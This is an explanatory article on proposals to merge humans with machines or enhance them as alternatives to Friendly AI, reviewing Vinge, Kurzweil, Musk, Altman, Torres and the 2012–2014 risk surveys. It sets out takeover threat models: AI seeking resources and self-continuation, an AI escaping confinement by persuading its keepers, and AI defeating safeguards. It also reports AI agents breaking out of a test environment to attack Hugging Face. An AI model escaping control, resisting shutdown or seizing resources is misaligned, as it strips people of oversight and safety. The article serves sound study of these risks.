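# Merging with Machines and Human Enhancement as Alternatives to Friendly AI

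## What does it mean to merge with machines instead of building Friendly AI?

In the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence, merging with machines is the proposal that people should raise their own mental abilities until they can compete with very capable AI. Its supporters have considered brain implants, artificial extensions of the brain, working copies of human minds on computers, and drugs or genetic changes. The rival programme, Friendly AI, leaves people as they are and tries to build machines whose goals are good for humans. Some writers want both, and an important question is whether enhancement can replace safe AI or only help people build it.

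### The machines in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with such systems, contrasts AGI with "narrow" AI, which may beat everyone at chess but be unable to do anything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any mind that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller 2025). His definition leaves open what that mind runs on, so an enhanced or copied brain could qualify, at least in principle.

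Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an AI built so that its goals are, and stay, good for humans. His definition in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) covers every AI advanced enough to make real-world plans, including AIs far beyond human level. It rules out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. Yudkowsky expected such safeguards to work well for a while and then fail completely. The goals also have to survive the AI's changes to itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, kept current until 2013, suggests that the main difficulty may be building a general intelligence that keeps a goal while it rewrites its own code.

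Most researchers now use the term "alignment", which means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. The term covers much of what Friendly AI was about, but also the everyday behaviour of current systems.

Once an AGI has great power, it can do great harm without bearing anyone ill will. More resources help with almost any goal, and so does staying switched on, so even an AI with a harmless-sounding goal has reason to seek both, whoever else needs the resources. People, in Yudkowsky's well-known phrase, are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Sotala and Yampolskiy describe two ways in which AGI could gain such power. It could happen slowly, as employers hand over more and more work because machines do it better or more cheaply, and decisions go with the work until nobody can easily take them back. It could also happen suddenly, for example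 after a breakthrough that lets AGI run on far less hardware, or once AGI becomes good enough to improve its own software quickly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* recounts the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that machines able to make themselves smarter would soon leave human intelligence far behind.

Giving a machine a kinder goal does not obviously help. In MIRI's example, a superintelligence told to maximise human happiness finds it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting in jars than to build a world they would enjoy. All this was reasoning from first principles about agents that pursue a goal very efficiently. Sotala and Yampolskiy's examples from working systems are modest. They cite automated trading that contributed to the 2010 stock market "flash crash" and credit cards mistakenly flagged as stolen. In both cases, software acted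 before a supervisor could step in, which is a real problem but far from software gathering power.

### Changing the humans instead of the AI

Bostrom calls the engineers' task the control problem. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a commentary on his book from the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes it as the problem people face when they create a superintelligence or a system that will become one. Solutions fall into two families, which *Motivation selection method*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, briefly contrasts. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and the usual example is a machine that answers questions from inside a box with no internet connection. Motivation selection shapes the AI's goals.

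Enhancing humans does not fit neatly into either family because it leaves the AI's goals unchanged, even if they are indifferent to people. Enhancement changes how well people can resist the AI, bargain with it or do without it. Sotala and Yampolskiy accordingly class it as a societal response, like regulation, separate from external constraints on AGI and safe internal design. Bostrom does list augmentation under motivation selection, but he means enhancing a mind that already has acceptable motives until it becomes the superintelligence itself.

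For Erler and Müller, a technology enhances a person if it improves some aspect of their functioning beyond what is normal, or gives them a capability that unenhanced people lack. On the usual view, a calculator does neither, because it does the arithmetic without improving its owner's grasp of it. Merging requires more than enhancement: a human mind and a machine must be joined so closely that they think and act as one system. Someone who consults an AI model all day has a very good tool. Philosophers still debate whether a tool can become part of the mind that uses it, but the safety argument for merging requires more than heavy use, since a person who depends on an AI's advice is still exposed to whatever goals that AI pursues.

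Writers on the subject have four main routes in mind.

- A brain–computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain into a computer, writes signals into the brain, or does both. Some versions need surgery to place electrodes, while others record through the scalp; existing devices mostly serve patients, and a faster connection is not yet a better mind.
- Gradual replacement swaps parts of the body or brain for artificial ones. A close relative is the exocortex, a hypothetical artificial extension of the brain that works with it as its own parts work with one another.
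- Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of the mind on a computer. The copy, called an upload, could in theory run fast and multiply, but nobody can yet make one of a human.
- Biological enhancement uses drugs, genes or other changes to living tissue. MIRI's example is a strain of mice whose memory improved when researchers raised the activity of a single gene, which is encouraging news chiefly for mice.

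An upload running at a million times normal speed would do about eleven and a half days of human thinking every second. MIRI says it would do more than 31 years' worth, but that would take a speed-up of a billion. Eleven days of thought per second would still be an extraordinary advantage, if anyone could build such an upload.

### The argument in four premises

Supporters of merging seldom set out their case step by step. Put in order, it needs four claims:

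1. The danger from AI comes from a gap in ability between humans and AI.
2. Enhancement can close that gap in time.
3. Enhanced humans keep values worth keeping.
4. Enhanced humans can protect everyone else, and will.

If all four premises hold, people could survive the arrival of AGI without first solving the problem of Friendly AI. If one fails, merging may still do some good, but it is no longer an alternative to Friendly AI. The questions that follow test these premises, each of which has an obvious weak point.

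To close the gap in ability, humans would have to match AI's numbers and speed as well as its intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy grant that gains in AGI capability would in principle be no problem if humans could improve to the same level. But they also point out that an AGI could be dangerous without being more intelligent than a person. It could copy itself, the copies might coordinate better than people do, and a mind that thought twice as fast would have an advantage whenever time was short. Even if humans kept up in all these ways, the two sides might want different things, and equally powerful human groups have often gone to war.

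Timing lends itself to some simple mathematics. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, models AI ability as growing exponentially:

A(t) = A(0)e^(kt)

Here t is time and k is the growth rate. AI draws level with the unaided human brain, whose ability is H, at time t₁. Suppose that enhancement adds a fixed amount D to human ability. AI then catches up with the enhanced human at a later time t₂, and the delay follows from the equation:

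t₂ − t₁ = ln(1 + D/H) / k

Doubling human ability (D = H) would delay the point at which AI overtakes humans by exactly one doubling time of AI ability. If AI ability doubled every year, the delay would be one year, and making people ten times as able would extend it to a little over three years. To stay level with AI permanently, enhanced humans would have to keep improving at the same rate, which is much harder than enhancing them once.

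The model treats ability as a single number, and Kitamura has no measurements to put into it, so it cannot predict when t₁ or t₂ falls. Kitamura concludes that interfaces alone cannot compete with advanced AI, and that people would also need brain organoids, tissue grown from stem cells and joined to the brain. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the thinking that makes a person's consent valid must happen in their own brain, which caps what an external machine can contribute. Without the assumption, there is no cap. The logarithm does not depend on this assumption, and it is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that one good implant will be enough.

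Enhancement starts with an advantage on values, because a person already cares about other people, more or less, while a machine has to get its goals from somewhere. MIRI warns in its FAQ that a superintelligent machine would probably have motives quite unlike ours, and makes whole brain emulation the one exception. But the FAQ also lists emulation among the designs whose eventual goals would be very hard to predict after much self-improvement, so the human values it starts with may not last.

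In 2001, Yudkowsky asked whether it would be safer for an uploaded human, or a community of them, to become the first superintelligence. He concluded that it would not, even if someone already had a working uploading device. He thought a proper Friendly AI should be plainly more trustworthy than any human, and he proposed to check this with "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI would have to choose well with half its mind shut down, false information coming in and biases added on purpose. But this compares an AI that has passed every test with people as they are. Those who favour enhancement tend to doubt that anyone will build such an AI in time, and the comparison doesn't address that doubt. Yudkowsky did allow that the world might have to settle for a less thoroughly proven AI if the extra risk was small compared with the risk of waiting. The choice is then between two imperfect candidates,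 and nobody had good estimates of how safe either would be.

The premise that merging would also protect people who don't merge gets the least attention. Unless the whole population is enhanced at once, some people will be far more able than the rest, and the rest will have to rely on them. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider uploading a research team and running it much faster than ordinary humans, so that it has more time to work on AI safety. They note that such a group might wield tremendous power and would need to be extremely trustworthy. They also observe that uploads could help defend humanity even if they were not conscious, or were not the same people as the originals. Either possibility might still matter to someone volunteering to be uploaded.

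### Keeping up, or getting clever enough to make AI safe

Raising human intelligence can serve two quite different aims. One is to compete with AI, so that no machine can push people aside. Elon Musk argues for brain implants on these grounds. As Erler and Müller summarise his case, AI progress threatens to make people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with AI. They add that how this would happen is much less clear. To compete, people would have to match AI, or come close, and keep doing so as it improves.

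The other aim is to become clever enough to solve hard problems, including how to make AI safe. Some researchers would need to understand that problem better than today's researchers do before anyone builds an AI they cannot control, but they would not need to match a superintelligence. Yudkowsky argued that growing computing power reduces the intelligence needed to build an AI, because brute force can stand in for insight, but does not reduce the intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of Friendliness. More intelligent researchers might make up for that difference.

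Enhancing researchers is a more modest aim than keeping up with machines, and it is hardly an alternative to Friendly AI, since the enhanced researchers would be trying to build a safe machine. Evidence that enhancement would serve one aim is often poor evidence that it would serve the other. A drug that made scientists slightly better at their jobs would do almost nothing to help people compete with superintelligence, but it could still be useful in a safety laboratory.

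MIRI expected that brain–computer interfaces, if they raised human intelligence, would bring the intelligence explosion closer by helping people solve the hard problems of AI sooner. Sotala and Yampolskiy likewise say that cognitive enhancement could speed up the development of dangerous technologies in general. They mention a suggestion that it should be combined with moral enhancement, the use of technology to give people better motives. Without some such safeguard, the benefit depends on who gets the extra intelligence first and what they choose to work on.

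## Who proposed merging, and what did they expect from it?

Supporters of merging have made three different claims. Some predict that people will merge with machines whatever anyone decides. Some think merging would be good in itself. And some think it would reduce the risk from AI. Only this last claim makes merging an alternative to Friendly AI. A person can believe any of the three without the others, though the best-known advocates have tended to shift between them.

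### An easier road to superhuman minds

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that technology would produce minds greater than human within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point. Most people who imagined it had an AI project in mind, but Vinge also described another route, which he called intelligence amplification.

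He used the term broadly. Anything that helped people get information or pass it on counted to some degree, so a person with a doctorate and a good workstation was already an example, and could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. He wanted researchers to enter teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments, to build software that both guided its user and took guidance, and to treat the internet as a combined human and machine tool. Much of this is tool use rather than merging in the strict sense, but he also discussed direct links to the brain. He thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. A link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, if surgeons could place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. He thought it would be much harder to add a fast connection alongside the existing senses,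 and suggested letting the brain grow around one from the start, beginning with animal embryos.

He preferred this approach mainly because it looked easier. Nature has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so engineers could build on a working mind instead of first finding out what a mind is and then building all of it in a machine. He did not want anyone to cut AI research, which he expected to help with amplification and to benefit from it.

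Vinge also doubted the AI safety methods then under discussion. He expected confinement to fail, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led the masters to open the door. He thought building rules into the machine's mind was no better, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would then favour more dangerous models.

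Vinge had hoped to conclude that amplification was the safe choice, but wrote that he could not. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. In the best outcome he could describe, humans become their own successors and treat those who stay unaltered well.

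One of the earliest careful arguments for merging gives up the claim that it is safe, for reasons that later advocates seldom address. Its argument about the ease of merging also looks weaker now, because AI has advanced much faster than brain links, although networks and portable computers did spread as its author hoped.

### Integration instead of a guarantee

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected machines to reach human-level intelligence in about 2029, and humans and computers to have essentially merged by about 2045, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Between those dates, Kurzweil expected interfaces to come first, like those doctors were already implanting in a few patients. Then nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell, would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with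 both neurons and computers outside the head. Finally, the artificial part of a person's thinking would outgrow the biological part.

That last step follows from Kurzweil's assumptions that the biological brain's capacity is more or less fixed and that the artificial part doubles in power at least once a year. If the artificial part starts with a thousandth of the brain's capacity and doubles yearly, it matches the brain after about ten years and does 99.9 percent of the thinking after twenty. A person who began as a human with a small implant would by then be almost entirely a machine.

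Ray Kurzweil's forecast for AI has held up far better than his forecast for the brain. In 2005 he expected brain nanobots in the late 2020s. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, but expected nanobots to connect the outer layers of the brain to the cloud in the 2030s.

Kurzweil thought no design could guarantee that a very capable AI would be safe, because a greater intelligence would always find a way around a lesser one's safeguards. He relied on integration instead. He expected advanced AI to emerge from many separate projects and end up inside people's bodies and brains, where it would share human values because it would be part of the humans who held them. He therefore advised fostering good values in society now, such as liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge, so that the merged civilisation would inherit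 them.

There are two problems with this. The first is that Kurzweil's argument against technical safeguards only covers safeguards that an AI would want to get around. Yudkowsky's programme aimed to build an AI that shared people's goals, which would have little reason to get around them, however intelligent it was. Kurzweil may still have been right that nobody can be certain of building such an AI, but the gap in intelligence between people and AI doesn't show that.

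The second problem is that Kurzweil's own dates put human-level AI about sixteen years before the merger. Throughout that period, machines at least as capable as people would exist without being integrated with them. The machines of the 2030s would therefore lack human values unless they acquired them some way other than integration, and finding such a way was the problem Friendly AI was trying to solve. Kurzweil also conceded that human-machine hybrids would keep pace with pure machines only for a time.

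Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, wanted to link human nervous systems to computers and, through them, to each other. He thought machines would otherwise come to dominate people, and he expected those who refused to upgrade to be left behind. In 2002 surgeons placed an array of 100 electrodes in a nerve in his left arm, and he used the nerve's signals to move a robotic hand on the other side of the Atlantic. His wife also had electrodes put in her arm so that the couple could exchange simple nerve signals.

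The Canadian computer scientist Peter Turney had considered joining people to machines as early as 1991, as part of the problem of controlling superintelligent machines. In a 2012 chapter on "competitive balance", the neuroscientist Randal Koene went further and argued for what he calls substrate-independent minds, whose functions can run on something other than a biological brain. His main route was copying brains into computers, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had described in the 1980s. Koene wanted people to stay competitive by becoming able to change as machines do, since a mind that can only run on a biological brain cannot move to better hardware.

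### From essays to companies

Elon Musk took up the idea in 2016, the year he founded Neuralink. At a conference that June, he said that people were already cyborgs because their phones gave them superpowers and they had a partial copy of themselves online. According to a report carried by TechYes, he thought the slow connection between person and device was holding people back, and that the solution was a "neural lace" that would merge them symbiotically with digital intelligence. Teslarati reported that in Dubai the next February he said only that a fast brain interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is the one that Friendly AI was meant to solve, and the usefulness problem was that machines might become better than people at every job.

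Musk explained his reasoning at greater length in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, an illustrated essay from April 2017. He feared that a small group might monopolise the power of AI, or that the AI might go rogue. He thought both were less likely if AI stayed linked to the will of a large number of people, because the outcome would then be one that many people wanted. To illustrate the first danger, he said it would be fine if everyone came from Krypton, but not if there were only one Superman and he had Hitler's personality. He had helped found OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, to spread AI widely, and he intended Neuralink to connect people to AI. He ruled out genetic enhancement because a child takes twenty years to grow up, and "we just don't have that amount of time".

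In a 2018 interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk said Neuralink's long-term aspiration was symbiosis with AI, so that governments and large corporations would not have a monopoly on intelligence. He warned that if people did nothing, they might end up living in small corners of the Earth, like the other primates.

The two dangers need different remedies. If one group controls the best AI, giving everyone else comparable abilities would help, provided that everyone can get them. But Neuralink is a company, so its customers would depend on a corporation for their extra intelligence and its software updates. If an AI goes rogue, it is no longer linked to anyone's will, even if other AIs still are. Musk's argument therefore depends on the linked AIs being strong enough to restrain the unlinked ones, and he did not explain why they would be.

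Musk's predicted dates have slipped. In 2017 he thought people without disabilities would be using the technology in eight to ten years, or by 2027 at the latest. Neuralink's first human patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received his implant in January 2024, as Vance recounts in *The Merge*, a profile for LIFE magazine. Musk's stated purpose has changed much less. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that he planned to increase production of the implants this year so that humans could keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go wrong.

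Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that the merge had begun a few years earlier. Phones tell people what to do and when, he said, and social media feeds determine how they feel. People improve the algorithms, and the algorithms change people. He thought this "probably cannot be stopped". He also thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it would be better to have one team whose members all care about each other's well-being. Otherwise, he wrote, humans might only start up digital intelligence and then fade away.

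The essay's examples of merging fit badly with its idea of people and machines as one team. Altman counted becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as one form of merge, but such a friendship does not give the chatbot and its user a common goal. As evidence that the merge had begun, he said that feeds and phones were steering people, himself included. He described becoming addicted to the internet and finding the algorithms very hard to resist, which looks more like losing to a machine than being on a team with it.

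Altman sounded calmer by June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the merge happens slowly". He expected many people to go on living much as before, while at least some would decide to "plug in". In July 2026 he told a podcast that the singularity had arrived. Musk said the same on X that month, after agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Both men were referring to an advance in AI alone, not to implants, and the merger that Kurzweil had made part of the singularity had not happened.

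Altman also has a company in the field. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced on January 15 that OpenAI was joining the first funding round of Merge Labs, a brain-interface laboratory, and named Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". The round raised $252 million, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. The *Financial Times* had reported in August 2025 that Altman would not invest his own money, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The founders hope to read activity across much of the brain without putting electrodes into the tissue, using ultrasound and proteins that make neurons easier to detect. One of them, Alex Blania, expects the work to take many years. Most of the technology does not yet exist in a form usable in a medical device.

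Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reported in September that Kurzweil had also joined a company, Subsense, as its product and vision advisor. The firm wants users to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. "Ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," Kurzweil said at the launch event. Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. The cap it showed its guests was a non-working model. Particles steered by magnets are much simpler than the nanobots Kurzweil had predicted for this decade.

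### Will it happen, should it happen, and would it help?

People who claim that merging will happen anyway usually point to competition. At the 2026 TED conference, D. Scott Phoenix predicted that someone at work will get a brain chip first, and that you will hold out for a while, as you did with the smartphone, but eventually give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with" (described in an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, 2026).

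That is plausible once a chip exists that makes healthy people better at their jobs. But it doesn't show when such a chip will exist, and a merger that comes after superintelligence is too late to protect anyone from it. Competition also doesn't reliably lead to safe choices. Vinge had used the same pressure to explain why companies would prefer AIs without strict rules, and it would push people towards whichever implant helped them most at work, even if another left them more in control.

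Some people value merging with machines for its own sake, whatever they think about AI risk. Kurzweil told the audience at Subsense that the whole point of humans is "to go to greater frontiers". Blania became convinced that a brain device matters as much as AGI because it would let people use AI to imagine more and understand things better. According to Olson, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to put off having children until implants can augment their intelligence. OpenAI's announcement about Merge Labs describes brain interfaces as a more natural way to use AI and contains no argument that they would make AI less dangerous.

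The claims differ in how much they depend on Friendly AI remaining unsolved. If it were solved tomorrow, Kurzweil would presumably carry on as before. Musk would still have his worry about monopoly and the medical uses of his implants, but he would lose much of his reason to hurry. Altman would no longer have reason to fear a conflict between two species, since a machine that reliably acted in humans' interest would not compete with them. Musk's and Altman's argument for merging as protection is therefore only as strong as the case that safe AI will fail or come too late, and neither has made that case in much detail.

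### An objection to the goal itself

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks people should not want merging to work, whereas most critics ask whether it would. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an essay for *The Nation*, Torres (2026) distinguishes technologies that enhance "humanity as humanity" from those that would turn people into something else. Torres accepts pacemakers and cochlear implants as the first kind but counts uploading as the second, because a mind that exists only as software, never ages and can swap memories with other minds would be so unlike a human that Torres would call it a new species. On this view, merging would itself replace humanity, so it cannot save humanity from being replaced by machines.

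This objection is a serious challenge to the idea of merging as protection, and it does not depend on any forecast. If the survivors are not human in a sense that matters, humans have not survived. Vinge similarly asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown enormously could have with the one it started from, though he did not conclude that people should refuse to grow. The objection is strongest against uploading and Kurzweil's last stage. It is much weaker against a modest implant that leaves its user recognisably the same person, and Torres gives no clear rule for when enhancement becomes replacement.

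Torres also asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on and who would get to merge, and predicts that the rich would never let everyone else join them. The founders of Merge Labs say they want a device that as many people as possible can use. Neither Torres's prediction about motives nor the company's hopes for its product settle the question. Vinge's reviewer raised the danger of an elite in 1993, and nobody selling implants has yet had to show how they would avoid creating one.

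Some of what Torres attributes to Altman goes beyond what Altman wrote. Torres's essay ends by saying that, on Altman's own account, most people will be enslaved and then eliminated, and that this is his "best-case scenario". In *The Merge*, Altman's best case, which readers may find naive, was a single team in which everyone cares about everyone else, and he hoped a merge would prevent the bad outcomes. Altman wrote this May that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Torres finds this hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier remarks about uploading.

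Torres agrees with Altman that the merge has begun, citing students who let chatbots write their coursework. When Torres asked a class of 350 whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate an entire assignment, two-thirds raised their hands. This is evidence of dependence, but it does not show how many students did it, because they were asked about their classmates. It is also an odd kind of merger, because the human does less thinking than before. Torres rejects the idea that any of this is unstoppable and calls for boycotts, protests, regulation and deliberately corrupting AI training data.

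## How did the risk surveys of 2012 to 2014 judge the idea?

Between 2012 and 2014, researchers who expected advanced AI to be dangerous began collecting and comparing proposals for dealing with it. Four works from those years considered merging or enhancement alongside other proposals. They disagreed about how to classify the idea. None dismissed it, and one called it feasible and likely to work, but it was not the main recommendation in any of them.

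### "If you can't beat them, join them"

*What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) reviewed dozens of proposals. The paradox is that people fear superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, illustrated it with a machine ordered to make everyone happy, much like MIRI's example of the people in jars.

He sorted the proposals into five groups. People could prevent the development of superintelligence, restrict what it has access to, or incorporate it into society through law and education. They could also build rules or goals into the machine, which he called self-monitoring and which included Friendly AI. He put everything else, including joining the machines, under "indirect solutions". That group also included the hope that machines would need humans for something, as in the film *The Matrix*, where they live off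 the heat of human bodies. Other proposals in it were declaring war on the machines, relying on luck, and letting the machines replace humanity because they are better. He seems to have put merging in this group mainly because it did not fit the other four.

Yampolskiy judged each proposal by whether people could carry it out and whether it would then work. He thought a worldwide ban was impractical, because no global government could enforce it and a rogue scientist could ignore it. Incorporating machines into society looked easy enough, but even a slightly intelligent machine would find the loopholes in human laws. Confinement would be extremely difficult but might provide a little more time. Friendly AI was "very likely to work if implemented correctly", but nobody knew how to build it.

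Merging was the only proposal that did well on both counts. He wrote that people could use implants or uploading to become as intelligent and powerful as the machines, and could supply the common sense that machines lacked. He thought implants were especially feasible. But he worried that merging might be a "Pyrrhic victory", in which people lost their own humanity while defending humanity as a whole.

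This verdict is generous, and he gave very little argument for it. A person's common sense helps only with the machine that person has joined. Yampolskiy recognized a similar difficulty with Friendly AI, which is that a friendly machine is unlikely to be easier to build than any other intelligent machine, so someone may build one that isn't friendly anyway. The same objection applies to merging, but he did not raise it there. He also quoted Peter Turney's suggestion that, if the link between a brain and a superintelligence were strong enough, it would make no sense to ask which controlled the other. That may be true, but everyone else would still want to know what the joined pair was going to do.

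Yampolskiy recommended exploring more than one method, including those with a small chance of success, provided they were unlikely to create significant new dangers. Whether merging meets that condition depends on how seriously one takes his warning about losing our humanity.

### Which kind of mind should come first?

In *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, an excerpt posted for comment, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) explained that they focused on digital intelligence rather than the cognitive enhancement of biological humans because digital minds have advantages, such as being easy to copy, that make them more likely to set off an intelligence explosion. A program can be copied onto another computer, whereas enhancement has to be repeated for each scientist.

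That reasoning counts against supporters of merging who favor drugs or genetic enhancement, but not against those who favor uploading, because uploads can be copied too. The interesting comparison is then between uploads and what Muehlhauser and Salamon called "de novo" AI, which is designed from scratch rather than based on a human mind.

Salamon took up the comparison in a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. She argued that emulation might help people build safe AI, though it is not a stable end state, and asked whether making emulation come first could be a long-term safety strategy.

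Muehlhauser and Salamon's general advice in 2012 was to put progress that reduces risk ahead of progress that increases it. They called this "differential intellectual progress". The aim, in a passage that Sotala and Yampolskiy quote, is that "we develop safe superhuman AIs before we develop (arbitrary) superhuman AIs".

Enhancement is hard to classify under that rule, since it could speed up dangerous research as well as safety research. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that the rule is difficult to apply even to ordinary technology. Better communication networks could give a dangerous AGI more computers to break into, or they could be better at resisting attack. Emulation has a similar problem, because research on copying brains might teach someone how to build AGI before anyone manages to copy a brain. They did not think this research would necessarily speed up AGI much, but they had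 no way to measure the effect.

### One of five promising proposals

The fullest assessment was *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser first put a draft online for a week of public comment, and said that they assessed the proposals from an "SI-ish point of view" (SI was the Singularity Institute). Sotala and Yampolskiy published it in 2013, without Muehlhauser as a co-author, as an 82-page technical report with more than 250 references. The journal *Physica Scripta* published its version in December 2014.

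The survey has three main parts. Societal proposals concern what people and institutions do. Human enhancement is one of the five proposals in this group. External constraints limit an AGI's ability to do damage, for example by confining it. Internal constraints are features of the AGI itself, such as its goals. External and internal constraints are both ways of designing AGI systems, so the survey's most basic division is between changing the AI and changing the world around it.

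| Societal proposal | What people would do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Ignore the risk or accept the outcome | Requires confidence that AGI is very remote, that it is no major risk, that early work is useless, or that human extinction would not matter |
| Integrate AGI with society | Rely on law, trade and good values | Needs safe AGIs to enforce the rules, so safe design should come first |
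| Regulate research | Set up review boards, treaties and funding for safety | Generally supportive, but unsure which approach would work best |
| Enhance human capabilities | Use implants, gradual replacement or uploading | Possibly a useful tool, but probably not enough |
| Relinquish the technology | Ban AGI or restrict computer hardware | Not viable |

In their introduction, Sotala and Yampolskiy name "merging with machines" as one of the five most promising proposals for the medium term. The others are regulation, confinement, Oracle AI (a system that only answers questions) and "motivational weaknesses", which are features that make an AGI easier to control. For instance, an AGI with easily satisfied goals would gain little by seizing more resources.

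Their conclusion was less enthusiastic. They considered confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses promising ways to help a careful team create safer AGI. Human enhancement, like regulation, could help "to somewhat reduce AGI risk", they wrote. They thought uploading "might buy us some time to develop safe AGI", but was "probably not a sufficient solution" by itself. They doubted that uploads would arrive before AGI, expected AGI to outperform uploads eventually, and worried about how competition might change the values of a large upload population.

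The introduction and conclusion can be reconciled because Sotala and Yampolskiy did not think any of the five medium-term proposals was enough. The three design proposals would not stop someone else from building an unsafe AGI, and would not reliably constrain a sufficiently advanced one. They thought people would eventually need to guarantee the safety of AGIs that act freely. The most reliable way to do this, if anyone could make it work, would be for an AGI to learn what humans value. They saw merging as a promising stopgap until then, whereas Kurzweil had presented it as the final goal.

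The phrase "merging with machines" is also misleading. In the survey section it refers to, "Enhance human capabilities", Sotala and Yampolskiy preferred uploading, which need not involve joining a person to an AI. They liked it because software is easier to inspect, alter and move to faster hardware than living tissue is. They were less hopeful about people whose brains remained partly biological, because the biological part would hold back the rest. The survey's endorsement therefore applies mostly to uploading, not to brain chips.

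### Enhanced humans as enforcers

Sotala and Yampolskiy give one of the best reasons for taking enhancement seriously only in a footnote. In discussing how to integrate AGIs with society, they argue that someone has to stop unsafe AGIs from gaining power. Ordinary humans could not do this for long, even in a soft takeoff, where AGI pulls ahead slowly enough for people to keep interacting with it. Safe AGIs would therefore have to do it, so people would first need to know how to build them. In the footnote, they refer readers to enhancement for proposals in which humans use technology to stay competitive and so prevent AGIs from gaining too much power.

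If that worked, society could police its AGIs without first solving the problem of safe design, and merging would be a true alternative to Friendly AI. It would have to work against nearly all AGIs, since Sotala and Yampolskiy insisted that making only some of them safe is not enough. A person who merges with one machine does not police the others, but a large group of enhanced people might. The enforcers would also need to be ready before a hard takeoff, in which an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. The arrangement would last only until AGIs surpassed the enforcers, as Sotala and Yampolskiy expected them to.

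Sotala and Yampolskiy did dismiss relinquishment. They knew of no general-purpose technology like AGI that people had given up for good, and saw no theoretical reason to expect that to happen. The writer Bill McKibben had cited China giving up seafaring in the 1400s and Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s. They replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. Anthony Berglas, who had proposed destroying existing computer processors, told them that he had changed his mind.

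Enhancement received much gentler treatment. After listing the problems with uploading, Sotala and Yampolskiy add that competition among uploads might be less harmful than it seems, and that people might find ways to make uploads more trustworthy. Uploading has no historical precedent either, but they have a theoretical reason to think it could help: uploads would share some of the advantages of digital minds, and might use them to control unsafe AGIs until someone built safe ones.

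They kept their favourable view when they revised the survey for a book in 2017. Merging with machines still came directly after regulation in the list of promising proposals, although the list was now for the "short term" instead of the medium term. This probably does not mean that they now expected implants or uploads sooner, because the other proposals moved too. The revision also added a heading for a new safe AI design, "approval-directed agents", which choose the actions their overseer would approve of. The part on enhancement kept its 2014 headings.

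Sotala and Yampolskiy did not say how long the medium term was. They began from predictions that AGI would arrive in twenty to a hundred years, so in 2014 a technology that needed a few decades of work could still have been ready before AGI. Such a technology has much less time now, which makes their verdict on merging harder to rely on.

### Bostrom's two uses for enhancement

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, too late for Sotala and Yampolskiy to take properly into account. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, divides the book into roughly three parts that follow its subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Enhancement plays very different roles in the parts on paths and strategies.

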